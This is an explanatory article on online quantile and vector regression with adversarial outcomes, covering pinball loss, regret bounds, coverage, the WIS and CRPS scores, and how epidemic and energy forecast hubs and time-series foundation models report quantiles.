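# Online quantile and vector regression against adversarial outcomes: regret bounds and their use in forecasting

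## What is a quantile or vector forecast, and how is it judged when outcomes may be adversarial?

Online quantile and vector regression are methods for making repeated numerical forecasts, where the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. A quantile forecast is a number that the outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability. A hospital that wants enough beds on nine days out of ten needs the 0.9-quantile of tomorrow's admissions rather than the average. A vector forecast is a list of numbers for several related quantities, such as admissions at each of twenty hospitals. In regression, the forecasts may depend on features, which are facts available beforehand, such as the day of the week or last week's figures.

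The guarantees of most statistical methods assume that the data come from a stable random source. Online learning, the branch of computer science behind online quantile and vector regression, drops that assumption. Its guarantees hold, sometimes under a mild technical condition, for every sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent chooses to make the forecasts fail. People who forecast hospital admissions or electricity demand rarely face a real opponent. Proofs use one because a bound that holds in the worst case also covers a new virus variant, a change in how hospitals report or a slow drift in demand, without anyone having to predict which will occur. These guarantees are weaker than a guarantee of accuracy, and much of the subject is about working out exactly what they do guarantee.

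### The protocol, and what the adversary may know

Forecasting proceeds in rounds t = 1, 2, …, T. In round t, the forecaster sees the features x_t, commits to a forecast p_t, and then sees the outcome y_t. A loss function of p_t and y_t measures how bad the forecast was. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) surveys the field using this setup and makes no statistical assumptions about the source of the sequence. The sequence may be random, fixed in advance, or chosen in response to the forecaster, as when spammers adapt to an email filter.

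In some versions, the forecaster chooses a probability distribution over forecasts, and the forecast is drawn at random from it. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) uses this version for quantiles. After the forecaster chooses a distribution, an opponent called Nature, who may know that distribution and the features, chooses a distribution over outcomes in a known interval. The forecast and the outcome are then drawn. The protocol for vectors is the same, except that forecasts and outcomes lie in a bounded convex region of d-dimensional space, such as a cube.

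The adversary always knows the algorithm and everything that happened in earlier rounds, but settings differ in how much it knows about the current forecast. This difference can decide whether a guarantee is possible. Suppose the forecaster must answer yes or no, and the adversary hears the answer before fixing the outcome. The adversary can pick the opposite every time, so the forecaster makes T mistakes in T rounds, whatever algorithm it uses. Yet either "always yes" or "always no" makes at most T/2 mistakes on the same sequence. Shalev-Shwartz credits this result to Cover and shows that the forecaster can avoid it by choosing its answer at random, provided the adversary must fix the outcome before the answer is drawn. The adversary may still know the probabilities. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected gap between the forecaster's mistakes and those of the better constant rule then falls from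 at least 5,000 to at most 59.

If the forecaster may name any number in an interval, and the loss is convex in the forecast (roughly, bowl-shaped), then the loss from forecasting the average of a distribution is never higher than the expected loss from drawing a forecast at random from it. The losses for quantiles and vectors below are both convex, so a forecaster who only wants a low total loss does not need to randomize.

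The trouble returns when someone checks the forecasts with a test that is discontinuous in the forecast. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) discusses an example of Dawid's in which the forecast is the probability of an event. The adversary makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and prevents it otherwise. Every deterministic method fails a test that separates the rounds at 0.5, because the event always happens when the forecast is below 0.5 and never happens when it isn't. With the method proposed in that paper, however, the forecasts in Dawid's example settle towards 0.5, and only an observer able to tell 0.4999 from 0.5 would notice anything wrong. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) presents two solutions. Deterministic forecasts work if the tests vary continuously with the forecast, and randomised forecasts work if the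 tests are arbitrary. Very little randomness is needed. The quantile algorithm of Dwork and colleagues draws each forecast from at most two points, and the distance between them shrinks at least as fast as 1/t³, so the adversary in effect knows the forecast up to a rounding error.

Whether an outcome counts as at or below a quantile forecast changes abruptly at the forecast itself, so an adversary able to place outcomes exactly could put each one just above it. To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues require Nature to draw outcomes from a Lipschitz distribution. This means that, for some constant ρ, moving the forecast by a distance h changes the probability that the outcome lies at or below it by at most ρh. Nature may pick a new distribution every round, knowing the forecaster's distribution, but cannot give any single point positive probability. This rules out some real data, such as daily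 deaths in a small county, which are zero on most days.

### Quantiles and the pinball loss

The cumulative distribution function F(z) is the probability that the outcome is at most z. The quantile at level q is the value at which F reaches q. If F equals q over an interval, several values qualify, and the convention is to take the smallest (Koenker, 2016, *Quantile regression 40 years on*). The median is the quantile at level 0.5.

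Unlike averages, quantiles are local. If the largest tenth of all outcomes were multiplied by a hundred, the median would not change, but the mean could end up far from any typical outcome. In finance and weather, where outcomes are noisy and extremes are common, the mean can therefore be a poor guide to what will happen, and people often want an estimate of a bad or good case instead.

A forecaster sees outcomes, though, and never sees the true quantile. Scoring a quantile forecast takes a loss that depends on the outcome alone and is nevertheless smallest, on average, at the quantile. The pinball loss does this:

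- q(y − p) if the outcome y is at or above the forecast p;
- (1 − q)(p − y) if the outcome is below it.

With q = 0.9 and a forecast of 100 admissions, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 if 110 patients arrive and 0.1 × 10 = 1 if 90 arrive. A forecast that is too low therefore incurs nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. At q = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so both errors give a loss of 5.

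To see why this lopsided score leads to the quantile, suppose the outcome has distribution function F and the forecaster raises p by a tiny amount h. With probability 1 − F(p) the outcome lies above the forecast, and the loss falls by qh. With probability F(p) it lies at or below, and the loss rises by (1 − q)h. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − q)F(p) − q(1 − F(p)) = F(p) − q.

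This is negative below the quantile and positive above it, so the expected loss is smallest where F(p) = q. For an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 100, with q = 0.9, the expected loss is 12.5 at a forecast of 50, falls to 4.5 at 90, and rises to 5 at 100. The loss rises slowly above the quantile, which is one reason that visibly different forecasts can have similar average pinball losses.

In a single round there is no F, only one outcome, and the slope of the loss takes one of two values: −q if the outcome was above the forecast, 1 − q if it was below. When the two coincide the loss has a kink, and every slope from −q to 1 − q is a subgradient, meaning the slope of a line that touches the loss at that point and nowhere rises above it. Choosing 1 − q at the kink gives one formula for all cases:

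1{y_t ≤ p_t} − q,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Nearly every quantile algorithm runs on this quantity. It records on which side of the forecast the outcome fell and nothing else, so an outcome 10 above the forecast and an outcome 10,000 above it count the same. It also never exceeds 1 in size, however wild the data.

### Vector forecasts and squared error

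For a vector forecast, the forecast p_t and the outcome y_t are both lists of d numbers. The usual loss is the squared error ‖y_t − p_t‖², the sum of the squared differences across coordinates. If the forecast is (10, 20, 30) and the outcome is (12, 19, 33), the loss is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. When the outcome is random, the vector of means minimizes the expected squared error. A forecast of several quantiles of one outcome is also a list of numbers, but each entry has its own level and its own pinball loss.

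The gradient of the squared error in one round is 2(p_t − y_t), twice the forecast error, up to sign. It has the same role as 1{y_t ≤ p_t} − q for quantiles, but it grows with the size of the error. One very large outcome can therefore outweigh all earlier ones, so guarantees for vectors generally assume that outcomes lie in a bounded region, and they get worse as the region gets bigger.

### Regret

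No method has a small total loss on every sequence. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the adversary sees each forecast, then chooses an outcome of 1 if the forecast is below q and 0 otherwise. Whatever the forecast, the pinball loss is at least q(1 − q). At q = 0.9, that is at least 0.09 per round, or 900 over 10,000 rounds.

Whether a loss of 900 is bad depends on how much other forecasts would have lost. Suppose one outcome in ten was 1 and the rest were 0. Then every constant forecast between 0 and 1 also loses an average of 0.09 per round, so the forecaster did as well as any of them. If instead every outcome was 1 because the forecaster always stayed below 0.9, a constant forecast of 1 would have lost nothing on those outcomes.

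Regret makes this comparison exact. Fix a comparison class H of rules, each of which turns features into a forecast. The regret after T rounds is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule in H, which one picks with hindsight:

Regret = Σ ℓ(p_t, y_t) − min over h in H of Σ ℓ(h(x_t), y_t),

where ℓ is the loss and the sums run over all T rounds. A method has low regret if, on every sequence, this quantity grows more slowly than T; the forecaster's average loss then ends up no worse than that of the best rule, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero. The regret can even be negative, since the forecaster may change course during the sequence and the rule may not.

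The simplest class contains the constant forecasts. A common richer class contains the linear functions of the n features. Low regret against this class is a stronger guarantee, since a linear rule with an intercept can match any constant and often predicts much better. Perdomo and Recht (2025) stress in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that forecasts with low regret are only as good as the baseline. If no linear rule predicts admissions well, matching the best one is no great achievement, and a forecaster cannot tell from the theory beforehand whether this will be the case.

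Regret is also limited because it scores every rule on the outcomes that actually occurred. When a published epidemic forecast keeps people at home, a different forecast would have led to different outcomes, which regret does not measure. Dwork and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantees ensure only that no rule in the class looks better on the data the forecasts helped produce, so another rule might still have led to better data.

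### Coverage

People who use quantile forecasts tend to judge them by coverage, the share of rounds in which the outcome is at or below the forecast, which is a more direct measure than regret. For a q-quantile forecast, coverage should be q. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) calls the distance between the two the coverage error. If the outcome is at or below a 0.9-quantile forecast in 880 of 1,000 rounds, coverage is 0.88 and the error is 0.02. Coverage is correct if it approaches q as the number of rounds grows. The average of the subgradients 1{y_t ≤ p_t} − q equals coverage minus q, so an algorithm that keeps their sum small keeps coverage close to q.

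Correct coverage alone is a weak standard. Perdomo and Recht describe a forecaster who names the top of the possible range whenever coverage so far is at or below q, and the bottom otherwise. The coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, even though the forecaster never looks at an outcome. Such forecasts would have very high pinball loss. This is a good reason to check both coverage and pinball loss, along with stricter standards such as correct coverage within chosen subgroups of rounds, or swap regret, which measures regret separately on the rounds that share a forecast value.

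### Where the subject comes from

Koenker traces the asymmetric loss back at least to Edgeworth in 1888. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) first used it for regression at levels other than the median, fitting linear rules to a fixed set of data by minimising the loss. The adversarial setting came from a separate line of work. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) studied a decision-maker who must choose a point before seeing that round's convex cost. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) summarises Zinkevich's result as a regret of order √T for gradient descent against the best single choice in hindsight. Defensive forecasting, which chooses each forecast so that the new error cannot add to the errors already accumulated, began with a 2005 paper by Vovk and colleagues. They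 proved that, for any continuous strategy a gambler uses to bet against the forecasts, the forecaster can keep the gambler's capital from ever growing, whatever the outcomes. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* (2005) gives the same theorem for vector outcomes.

In 2024, Dwork and colleagues gave a single method for forecasting both quantiles and vectors, though their main concern was predicting which links will form in a social network, where each outcome is a yes or a no. Their algorithm for link prediction uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. They found that the same algorithm also works for quantiles and vectors if it accumulates the appropriate error, which is 1{y_t ≤ p_t} − q for a quantile and y_t − p_t for a vector.

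## Why do forecasters need several quantiles or a whole vector?

A shop has to order a perishable product before it knows the demand. Each unit of unmet demand costs it $7 in lost profit, and each unsold unit costs it $3. If it stocks p units and customers want y, its cost is 7(y − p) when y ≥ p and 3(p − y) when y < p. Dividing by 10 gives 0.7(y − p) and 0.3(p − y), which is the pinball loss at level 0.7. This rescaling doesn't change which order is cheapest on average, so the shop should order the 0.7-quantile of demand.

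At a stock equal to the 0.7 quantile of demand, one more unit would save $7 with probability 0.3 and waste $3 with probability 0.7, so its expected gain is zero. If demand is spread evenly between 0 and 100, stocking 70 units has an expected cost of $105, compared with $125 for stocking the mean of 50.

The right quantile level is the cost of a missing unit divided by the combined cost of a missing unit and a spare one. Someone for whom the two costs are equal needs the median. A hospital that considers a missing bed 19 times as bad as an empty one needs the 0.95-quantile. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) gives the example of a retailer who stocks up to the forecast 0.95-quantile of demand each week. If the forecasts have correct coverage, the retailer runs out in at most 5% of weeks.

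A public forecaster doesn't know every user's costs, so it makes sense to publish quantiles at many levels and let each user pick one. These quantiles have to be in order, since no distribution has a 0.6-quantile below its 0.5-quantile, but running a separate algorithm at each level often breaks that order.

### Scoring all the levels together

The obvious score for a report with many quantiles is the average of their pinball losses. Up to a constant, this is the average cost to a group of users, one for each level, who all act on the report. With every level between 0 and 1 included, twice this average is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard score for a whole forecast distribution. Let F now be the forecaster's distribution function, p(q) its q-quantile, and ℓ_q the pinball loss at level q. Then

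CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ ℓ_q(p(q), y) dq = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where the second integral runs over all values z that the outcome could take.

The two integrals add up the same losses in a different order. When the q-quantile p(q) is above the outcome y, its loss, (1 − q)(p(q) − y), is 1 − q for every unit of distance between them. At a value z above y, only levels above F(z) contribute, because only their quantiles are above z. Integrating 1 − q from F(z) to 1 gives (1 − F(z))²/2. At a value z below y, each level up to F(z) contributes q, and the integral is F(z)²/2. Since 1{y ≤ z} is 1 above the outcome and 0 below it, both results equal (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})²/2, and the factor 2 in the identity cancels the half.

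In the second integral, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, so the squared term is the squared error of a probability forecast for a yes-or-no question, such as whether admissions will stay within 100. The CRPS adds up these errors over every threshold. A forecaster who has a low CRPS is therefore useful, on average, both to people with different costs and to people who worry about different thresholds.

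The CRPS, for which lower is better, is in the units of the data and equals the absolute error if all the probability is on one number. A forecast spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a CRPS of 8.3 if the outcome is 50 and 33.3 if it is 100. A forecast of exactly 50 would score 0 and 50 for the same outcomes. Stating the uncertainty raises the CRPS a little when the middle of the forecast is right and lowers it more when the middle is badly wrong.

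### The weighted interval score

Epidemic forecasters usually describe their reports as central intervals. The central 80% interval, for instance, runs from the 0.1-quantile to the 0.9-quantile. Their usual score is the weighted interval score (WIS), which *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the de facto standard in the field. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how it works. An interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α gets the interval score

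IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

A wide interval is penalised for its width and a narrow one for its misses, and a miss costs more if the interval was meant to be nearly certain. With a median m and K intervals,

WIS = (½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) IS_{α_k}) / (K + ½).

The WIS is exactly twice the average pinball loss over the 2K + 1 reported levels. Each interval's ends, l and u, are the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. If the outcome y falls inside the interval, the two pinball losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which sum to (α/2)(u − l). If y is above u, they are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u), which sum to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). Both sums equal (α/2)IS_α, and the case below l is the mirror image. The remaining term, ½|y − m|, is the pinball loss of the median m. The bracket in the WIS is therefore the sum of all 2K + 1 pinball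 losses, and dividing it by K + ½, which is half of 2K + 1, gives twice their average.

Suppose a hospital's report has three levels, and either 110 or 150 patients arrive:

| Level | Forecast | Pinball loss if 110 arrive | Pinball loss if 150 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.1 × 70 = 7 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| 0.9 | 130 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
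| Sum | | 10 | 50 |
| Twice the average | | 6.7 | 33.3 |

The interval formula gives the same result. If 150 patients arrive, the 80% interval has width 50 and misses by 20, so its score is 50 + 10 × 20 = 250. Multiplying by its weight of 0.1 gives 25. The median adds another 25, and dividing the total of 50 by 1.5 gives 33.3. The formula also separates this loss into 3.3 from the interval's width and a penalty of 30 for forecasting too low.

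Bracher and colleagues used this breakdown to compare two models' one-week-ahead flu forecasts from the 2016/17 season. The models' intervals were about equally wide, but SARIMA had larger penalties for misses than KCDE and a worse average WIS (0.35 percentage points against 0.25). Yet SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of the outcomes and KCDE's contained all of them, so KCDE's coverage was further from the nominal 80% despite its better score.

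With 23 levels, the WIS is very close to the CRPS. Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the two scores across 26 models from the same flu season. The match can't be exact, partly because forecasters usually report extra levels near 0 and 1, which gives the tails slightly more weight than the CRPS does.

The main alternative, the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A list of quantiles doesn't determine that probability, least of all beyond the outermost quantile. The two scores can also disagree about which forecast is better. In an example by Bracher and colleagues, two forecasts of hospital bed need have 0.95-quantiles of 118 and 128, and 190 patients turn out to need beds. The lower forecast gets a slightly better logarithmic score because it is more spread out and gave 190 a bit more probability. The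 higher forecast gets a better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to 190. The higher forecast was clearly more useful for deciding how many beds to prepare, though both were bad.

### Reporting formats

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalizations from many research groups. It asked for quantiles at 23 levels, which give a median and 11 central intervals: 0.01, 0.025, every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99. Earlier flu forecasting contests had asked for the probability of each of a fixed set of ranges. Quantiles work at any scale, whereas Bracher and colleagues point out that sensible ranges are hard to fix in a new outbreak, where numbers differ enormously between places and weeks.

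The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now runs the successors. In its *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, teams submit forecasts every Wednesday for the country, the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, and can cover the previous week, the current week and the next three. They must submit quantiles of weekly hospital admissions for every place and week they cover, while forecasts of emergency department visits are optional. Last season's flu version, *FluSight 2025-2026*, had nearly the same main target. Teams could also submit quantiles for the season's highest weekly admissions and probabilities for the week of the peak.

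In early December, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) combined 53 forecasts from 43 groups into one, which put national flu admissions at 14,200 to 53,300 for the week ending December 19. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, which is a good reason not to plan around a single number.

The headline figures leave out most of the quantile levels. In October, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) gave about 3,600 admissions for one week, with a range of 2,500 to 5,800. If that is a 95% interval, like the one CDC gives for emergency visits, its upper end suits someone who considers a missing bed 39 times as bad as a spare one. The headline omits the shopkeeper's level of 0.7, which is one of the 23 levels that the original hub collected.

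Entrants in the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition had to forecast all 99 percentiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, and were scored by average pinball loss, which is half the WIS. The M5 competition, which began in 2020, used only nine levels: the median and the ends of four intervals, the widest of which was 99%.

Quantiles are also now the usual output of time-series foundation models, neural networks trained on a large, varied collection of series to forecast new ones without retraining. Amazon's model predicts quantiles at 21 levels: 0.01, every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, and 0.99. Its first report, *Chronos-2* (2025), explains that the two extreme levels are included for rare events and decisions about risk. In *Timestral*, Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) use the same 21 levels for a model from Mistral AI. They trained it on the pinball loss averaged equally over the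 levels, and it ranks first on three public benchmarks.

Other models have only the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. These include Google's TimesFM-3, according to *Foundation or Formula* (2026), and Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0, according to *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). Their widest interval is 80%, and they don't directly provide the quantile needed by anyone for whom a missing unit costs more than nine times as much as a spare one. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduced one of the three benchmarks that Timestral leads, evaluates quantile models at the same nine levels, so a good score there is no evidence of accuracy at the 0.99-quantile. Even the 21-level models lack 0.025 and 0.975, so a team would have to fill these in, for instance by interpolation, to complete the original hub's 23 levels.

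None of these models has a guarantee for adversarial outcomes. Their forecasts are still good inputs to online methods that do, because an online method can start from any existing forecast and correct it as outcomes arrive.

### Why separate forecasts don't settle a total

So far, each report has described one number. Suppose that two neighbouring regions share a reserve of hospital beds. Each expects 100 admissions with a standard deviation of 10, and the planner needs a forecast of the total. The expected total is 200, whatever the relation between the regions. Its spread is another matter. If r is the correlation between the two regions, the variance of the total is

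10² + 10² + 2r × 10 × 10 = 200 + 200r.

With no correlation, the standard deviation of the total is √200, or 14.1. At a correlation of 0.8, it is √360, or 19.0. Each region's forecast is the same in both cases, so the planner could not tell which case applies from separate forecasts, however detailed they were.

If both regions follow a normal distribution, adding their separate 0.9-quantiles gives the 0.9-quantile of the total only when the regions are perfectly correlated. Each region's 0.9-quantile is 112.8, so the sum is 225.6. The 0.9-quantile of the total is 218.1 with no correlation and 224.3 at a correlation of 0.8. With no correlation, 225.6 beds would be enough 96.5% of the time, so the planner would be paying for more beds than a 90% target requires.

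The same problem arises over time. Suppose a hospital has the correct 0.9-quantile of admissions for each of the next four weeks. The chance that admissions exceed the forecast in at least one week is 34% if the weeks are independent and 10% if admissions in all four rise and fall together. Bracher and colleagues note that separate weekly forecasts often reflect peak demand poorly, which is often what a hospital most needs to know.

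One remedy is to report samples from the joint distribution. In the flu rules for 2025–26, CDC let teams add exactly 100 simulated trajectories per location, each linking the current week to the following three. The highest week in each trajectory gives one possible value for the four-week peak, and the quantiles of the peak can be computed from all 100 values. CDC asked teams not to produce trajectories by sampling from their weekly quantiles, since that would lose the link between weeks. These trajectories connect weeks but not states, so they still don't give the distribution of the total for two regions. The hubs' shared data format does allow samples that are joint across locations, weeks, or both, according to its documentation, *Model output*.

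Data on related series can also improve the forecast for each one. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, tested Amazon's model on respiratory infections in 31 European countries. At horizons beyond one week, it had a better WIS than the combined forecast of the European hub's modelling teams, and it improved further when it processed the countries together. But it still outputs a separate set of quantiles for each country and week, without the correlation a planner would need to forecast the total for two countries.

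A planner who cares about one particular total can have it forecast as its own series, but this becomes impractical when there are many possible totals. Fifty states can be combined into about 10¹⁵ different totals, but 50 variances and 1,225 covariances are enough to give the standard deviation of every one. A vector forecast can include these variances and covariances if the forecaster also predicts the squares and products of the outcomes.

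## How small can regret be for a single quantile?

A forecaster facing adversarial outcomes can keep the regret for a single quantile to order √T over T rounds, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The regret per round shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The method that achieves this bound uses one line of arithmetic per round.

### Gradient descent on the pinball loss

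The forecaster starts with any number and, after each outcome, moves the forecast a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss. This is online gradient descent. With the subgradient g_t = 1{y_t ≤ p_t} − q and a step size η, the next forecast is

p_{t+1} = p_t − ηg_t.

The forecast rises by ηq if the outcome was above it and falls by η(1 − q) otherwise. At q = 0.9, one rise cancels nine falls. If outcomes lie in a known interval of length D, a forecast that would leave the interval is set to the nearest endpoint.

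To bound the regret, take any constant forecast u in the interval and follow the squared distance between p_t and u. Stopping at the end of the interval can only bring the forecast closer to u, so

(p_{t+1} − u)² ≤ (p_t − u)² − 2ηg_t(p_t − u) + η²g_t².

Because the pinball loss is convex, the forecaster's loss in round t exceeds that of u by at most g_t(p_t − u). Rearranging the inequality and adding up all T rounds cancels every squared distance except the first and the last. Dropping the last, which only helps, leaves

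Regret ≤ (p_1 − u)²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ g_t².

The first term is the price of starting in the wrong place, and it falls as the steps get bigger. The second is the price of overreacting to single outcomes, and it rises. Since p_1 and u are at most D apart and g_t is at most max(q, 1 − q) in size, the step size η = D/(max(q, 1 − q)√T) balances the two and gives

Regret ≤ D · max(q, 1 − q) · √T.

For D = 100 and q = 0.9, the bound is 1,800 after 400 rounds (4.5 per round) and 9,000 after 10,000 rounds (0.9 per round). If outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the ideal forecast of 90 loses 4.5 per round on average. The bound therefore allows about twice the ideal loss after 400 rounds and about 20% more than the ideal loss after 10,000.

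The bound is loose at levels near 0 or 1 because it treats every step as the larger of the two possible sizes. At q = 0.9, the larger step should happen in only about one round in ten. If the forecaster lets the forecast leave the interval, the sum of the g_t equals (p_1 − p_{T+1})/η, and the forecast never goes more than one step outside. The average of g_t is therefore close to 0. Since g_t² = q(1 − q) + (1 − 2q)g_t, the average of g_t² is close to q(1 − q), which at q = 0.9 is 0.09 rather than 0.81. Starting in the middle of the interval also halves the largest possible first distance. With a suitable step size, the regret is then at most ½D√(q(1 − q)T) plus a small term that does not grow with T. After 10,000 rounds this is about 1,520, or 0.15 per round, a sixth of the simpler bound.

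The best step size depends on both T and D. In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoid needing T by dividing each step by the square root of the sum of squared subgradients so far. This gives regret of order D√t after every round t. Other algorithms need neither T nor D, but their regret bounds are larger by a logarithmic factor. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) argue in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* that the usual algorithms of this type are not fully optimal at levels such as 0.95 or 0.99, because they implicitly treat rises and falls symmetrically.

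### Why √T is the limit

An adversary can force regret of order √T without even looking at the forecasts. In each round, let the outcome be 0 with probability q and D with probability 1 − q, independently of everything else. A forecast p between 0 and D has expected loss

q × (1 − q)p + (1 − q) × q(D − p) = q(1 − q)D,

which does not depend on p. Every forecaster therefore has an expected total loss of at least q(1 − q)DT, however clever the method.

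The best constant in hindsight does a little better, because it can profit from luck. Let N be the number of rounds with outcome 0. A constant forecast u has total loss

(T − N)qD + u(N − qT).

If there were more zeros than expected, the best choice is u = 0. If there were fewer, it is u = D, which lowers the loss by a further D(qT − N). The first part, (T − N)qD, has the same expected value as the forecaster's loss, so the expected regret is at least D times the average shortfall of zeros, counting a surplus as no shortfall. N has standard deviation √(q(1 − q)T) and is approximately normal when T is large, which makes that average √(q(1 − q)T/2π). Hence

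expected regret ≥ about D√(q(1 − q)T/2π).

Since this is an average over random sequences, some sequence must be at least as bad for the forecaster. For D = 100, q = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is about 1,200, while gradient descent guarantees 1,520. Apart from the small extra term, the two bounds differ by a factor of 1.25 at every level q, so no algorithm can improve much on gradient descent's worst-case guarantee against a constant forecast.

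### Rules that use features

The same method can compete with rules that use features. A linear rule with weights w_1, …, w_n forecasts w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n. The subgradient with respect to the weights is g_t x_t, so gradient descent becomes

w_{t+1} = w_t − ηg_t x_t.

When an outcome lands above the forecast, the weight of each positive feature goes up in proportion to that feature's size. If the feature vectors have length at most X and the forecaster competes with weight vectors of length at most B, the same proof, starting from zero weights, gives

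Regret ≤ B · X · max(q, 1 − q) · √T.

Outcomes can be as large as the adversary likes, since the proof uses only the size of g_t.

The regret bound depends on the number of features, n, through the lengths B and X. If every feature lies between −1 and 1 and every weight between −100 and 100, then B · X = 100n. At q = 0.9, after 10,000 rounds, the bound is 1.8 per round for two features and 18 per round for twenty. Adding features may make the best rule much better, but it also loosens the bound on regret against that rule.

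A kernel, which measures the similarity k(x, x′) between two inputs, allows curved rules as well. Each past round then contributes to the new forecast according to how similar its features were:

p_t = −η Σ_{s<t} g_s k(x_s, x_t).

The bound has the same form, but B is now the norm of the comparison rule in the kernel's function space, and X² is the largest value of k(x, x). The class of rules is infinite, but the guarantee is weaker for complicated rules because they have large norms. For yes-or-no outcomes, Dwork and colleagues achieve regret of order √T against infinite classes of this kind for many loss functions at once.

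Other classes that look simpler are impossible to compete with. Suppose each rule has a single cut-off c and forecasts 0 if a feature between 0 and 1 is below c, and 100 otherwise. The adversary first presents 0.5 and draws an outcome of 0 with probability q and 100 otherwise. If the outcome is 0, the next feature is 0.75; if it is 100, the next is 0.25. The adversary keeps halving the remaining range in this way, so some cut-off always fits every outcome so far. The rule with that cut-off loses nothing, while any forecaster loses 9 per round on average at q = 0.9, so the regret grows in proportion to T.

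In this attack, the adversary must place features ever more precisely, and after 30 rounds it is working within a billionth of the range. Smoothed online learning, a compromise between random and adversarial data, rules out such precision. The adversary still chooses the outcomes and can choose a new distribution of features every round, but that distribution cannot give any set of values more than 1/σ times its probability under some fixed base distribution. For example, if the base distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.1, an interval of width 0.001 has probability at most 1%.

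Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, proved that this restriction is enough. Their forecaster draws a random number for each past round. It multiplies each rule's past forecasts by these numbers, adds the results to the rule's past loss, and picks the rule with the smallest total. The randomness keeps the choice from changing with every new outcome. In round t the forecaster repeats this t times and averages the resulting forecasts. Apart from logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most of order V√(T/σ), where V measures the complexity of the class and is about n for linear rules. The theorem covers any convex loss with slope at most 1, including the pinball loss.

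The forecaster does not need to know σ, T or the base distribution, but does need a routine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class. Over 10,000 rounds, the procedure calls that routine about 50 million times. The researchers' first bound, for a different algorithm, grew as T^{3/4}. They improved the rate to √T after GPT-6 Astra, an AI model, proposed the Gaussian random numbers used in the final version.

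Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, improved the dependence on complexity from V to √V and found a matching lower bound for linear rules. However, they treat only squared error, and their algorithm serves to prove the bound but is impractical to run, because it keeps a weight for each of (2T + 1)^T hypotheses, or about 17 trillion for ten rounds.

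### Faster rates when the data are random

Real outcomes are often easier than the two-point example, and regret can then be logarithmic in T. The two-point example is hard because F equals q all the way from 0 to D, so the expected loss is flat and a forecaster cannot learn which end will turn out better. Independent draws from one distribution are therefore not enough to guarantee logarithmic regret, since the two-point outcomes were drawn that way.

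Chen and Ma (2024), in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, study how quickly a shop can learn the right amount to stock, which is a quantile of demand. If p* is the true quantile, the excess expected loss of a forecast p is

∫ (F(z) − q) dz, from p* to p.

If the density of the outcome is about f near p*, then F(z) − q is about f·(z − p*) there, and the excess is about f·(p − p*)²/2. The expected loss is now curved, so halving the error divides the excess by four. This curvature comes from averaging over random outcomes, since each round's pinball loss is still made of two straight lines.

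The simplest forecaster predicts the q-quantile of the t outcomes seen so far. This prediction is typically √(q(1 − q)/t)/f away from p*, so its average excess loss is about q(1 − q)/(2ft). Since the sum of 1/t over T rounds is roughly log T, the total excess loss grows logarithmically. For outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 100, f is 0.01, and at q = 0.9 the average excess loss is about 4.5/t. Over 10,000 rounds this totals about 44, whereas the two-point adversary could force 1,200.

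Chen and Ma show that every rate in between occurs. For example, if the density falls to zero at the quantile in proportion to the distance from it, the excess after t outcomes shrinks as t^{−3/4}, and its total over T outcomes grows as T^{1/4}. They also prove that no method can do better, even one that knows how fast the density falls.

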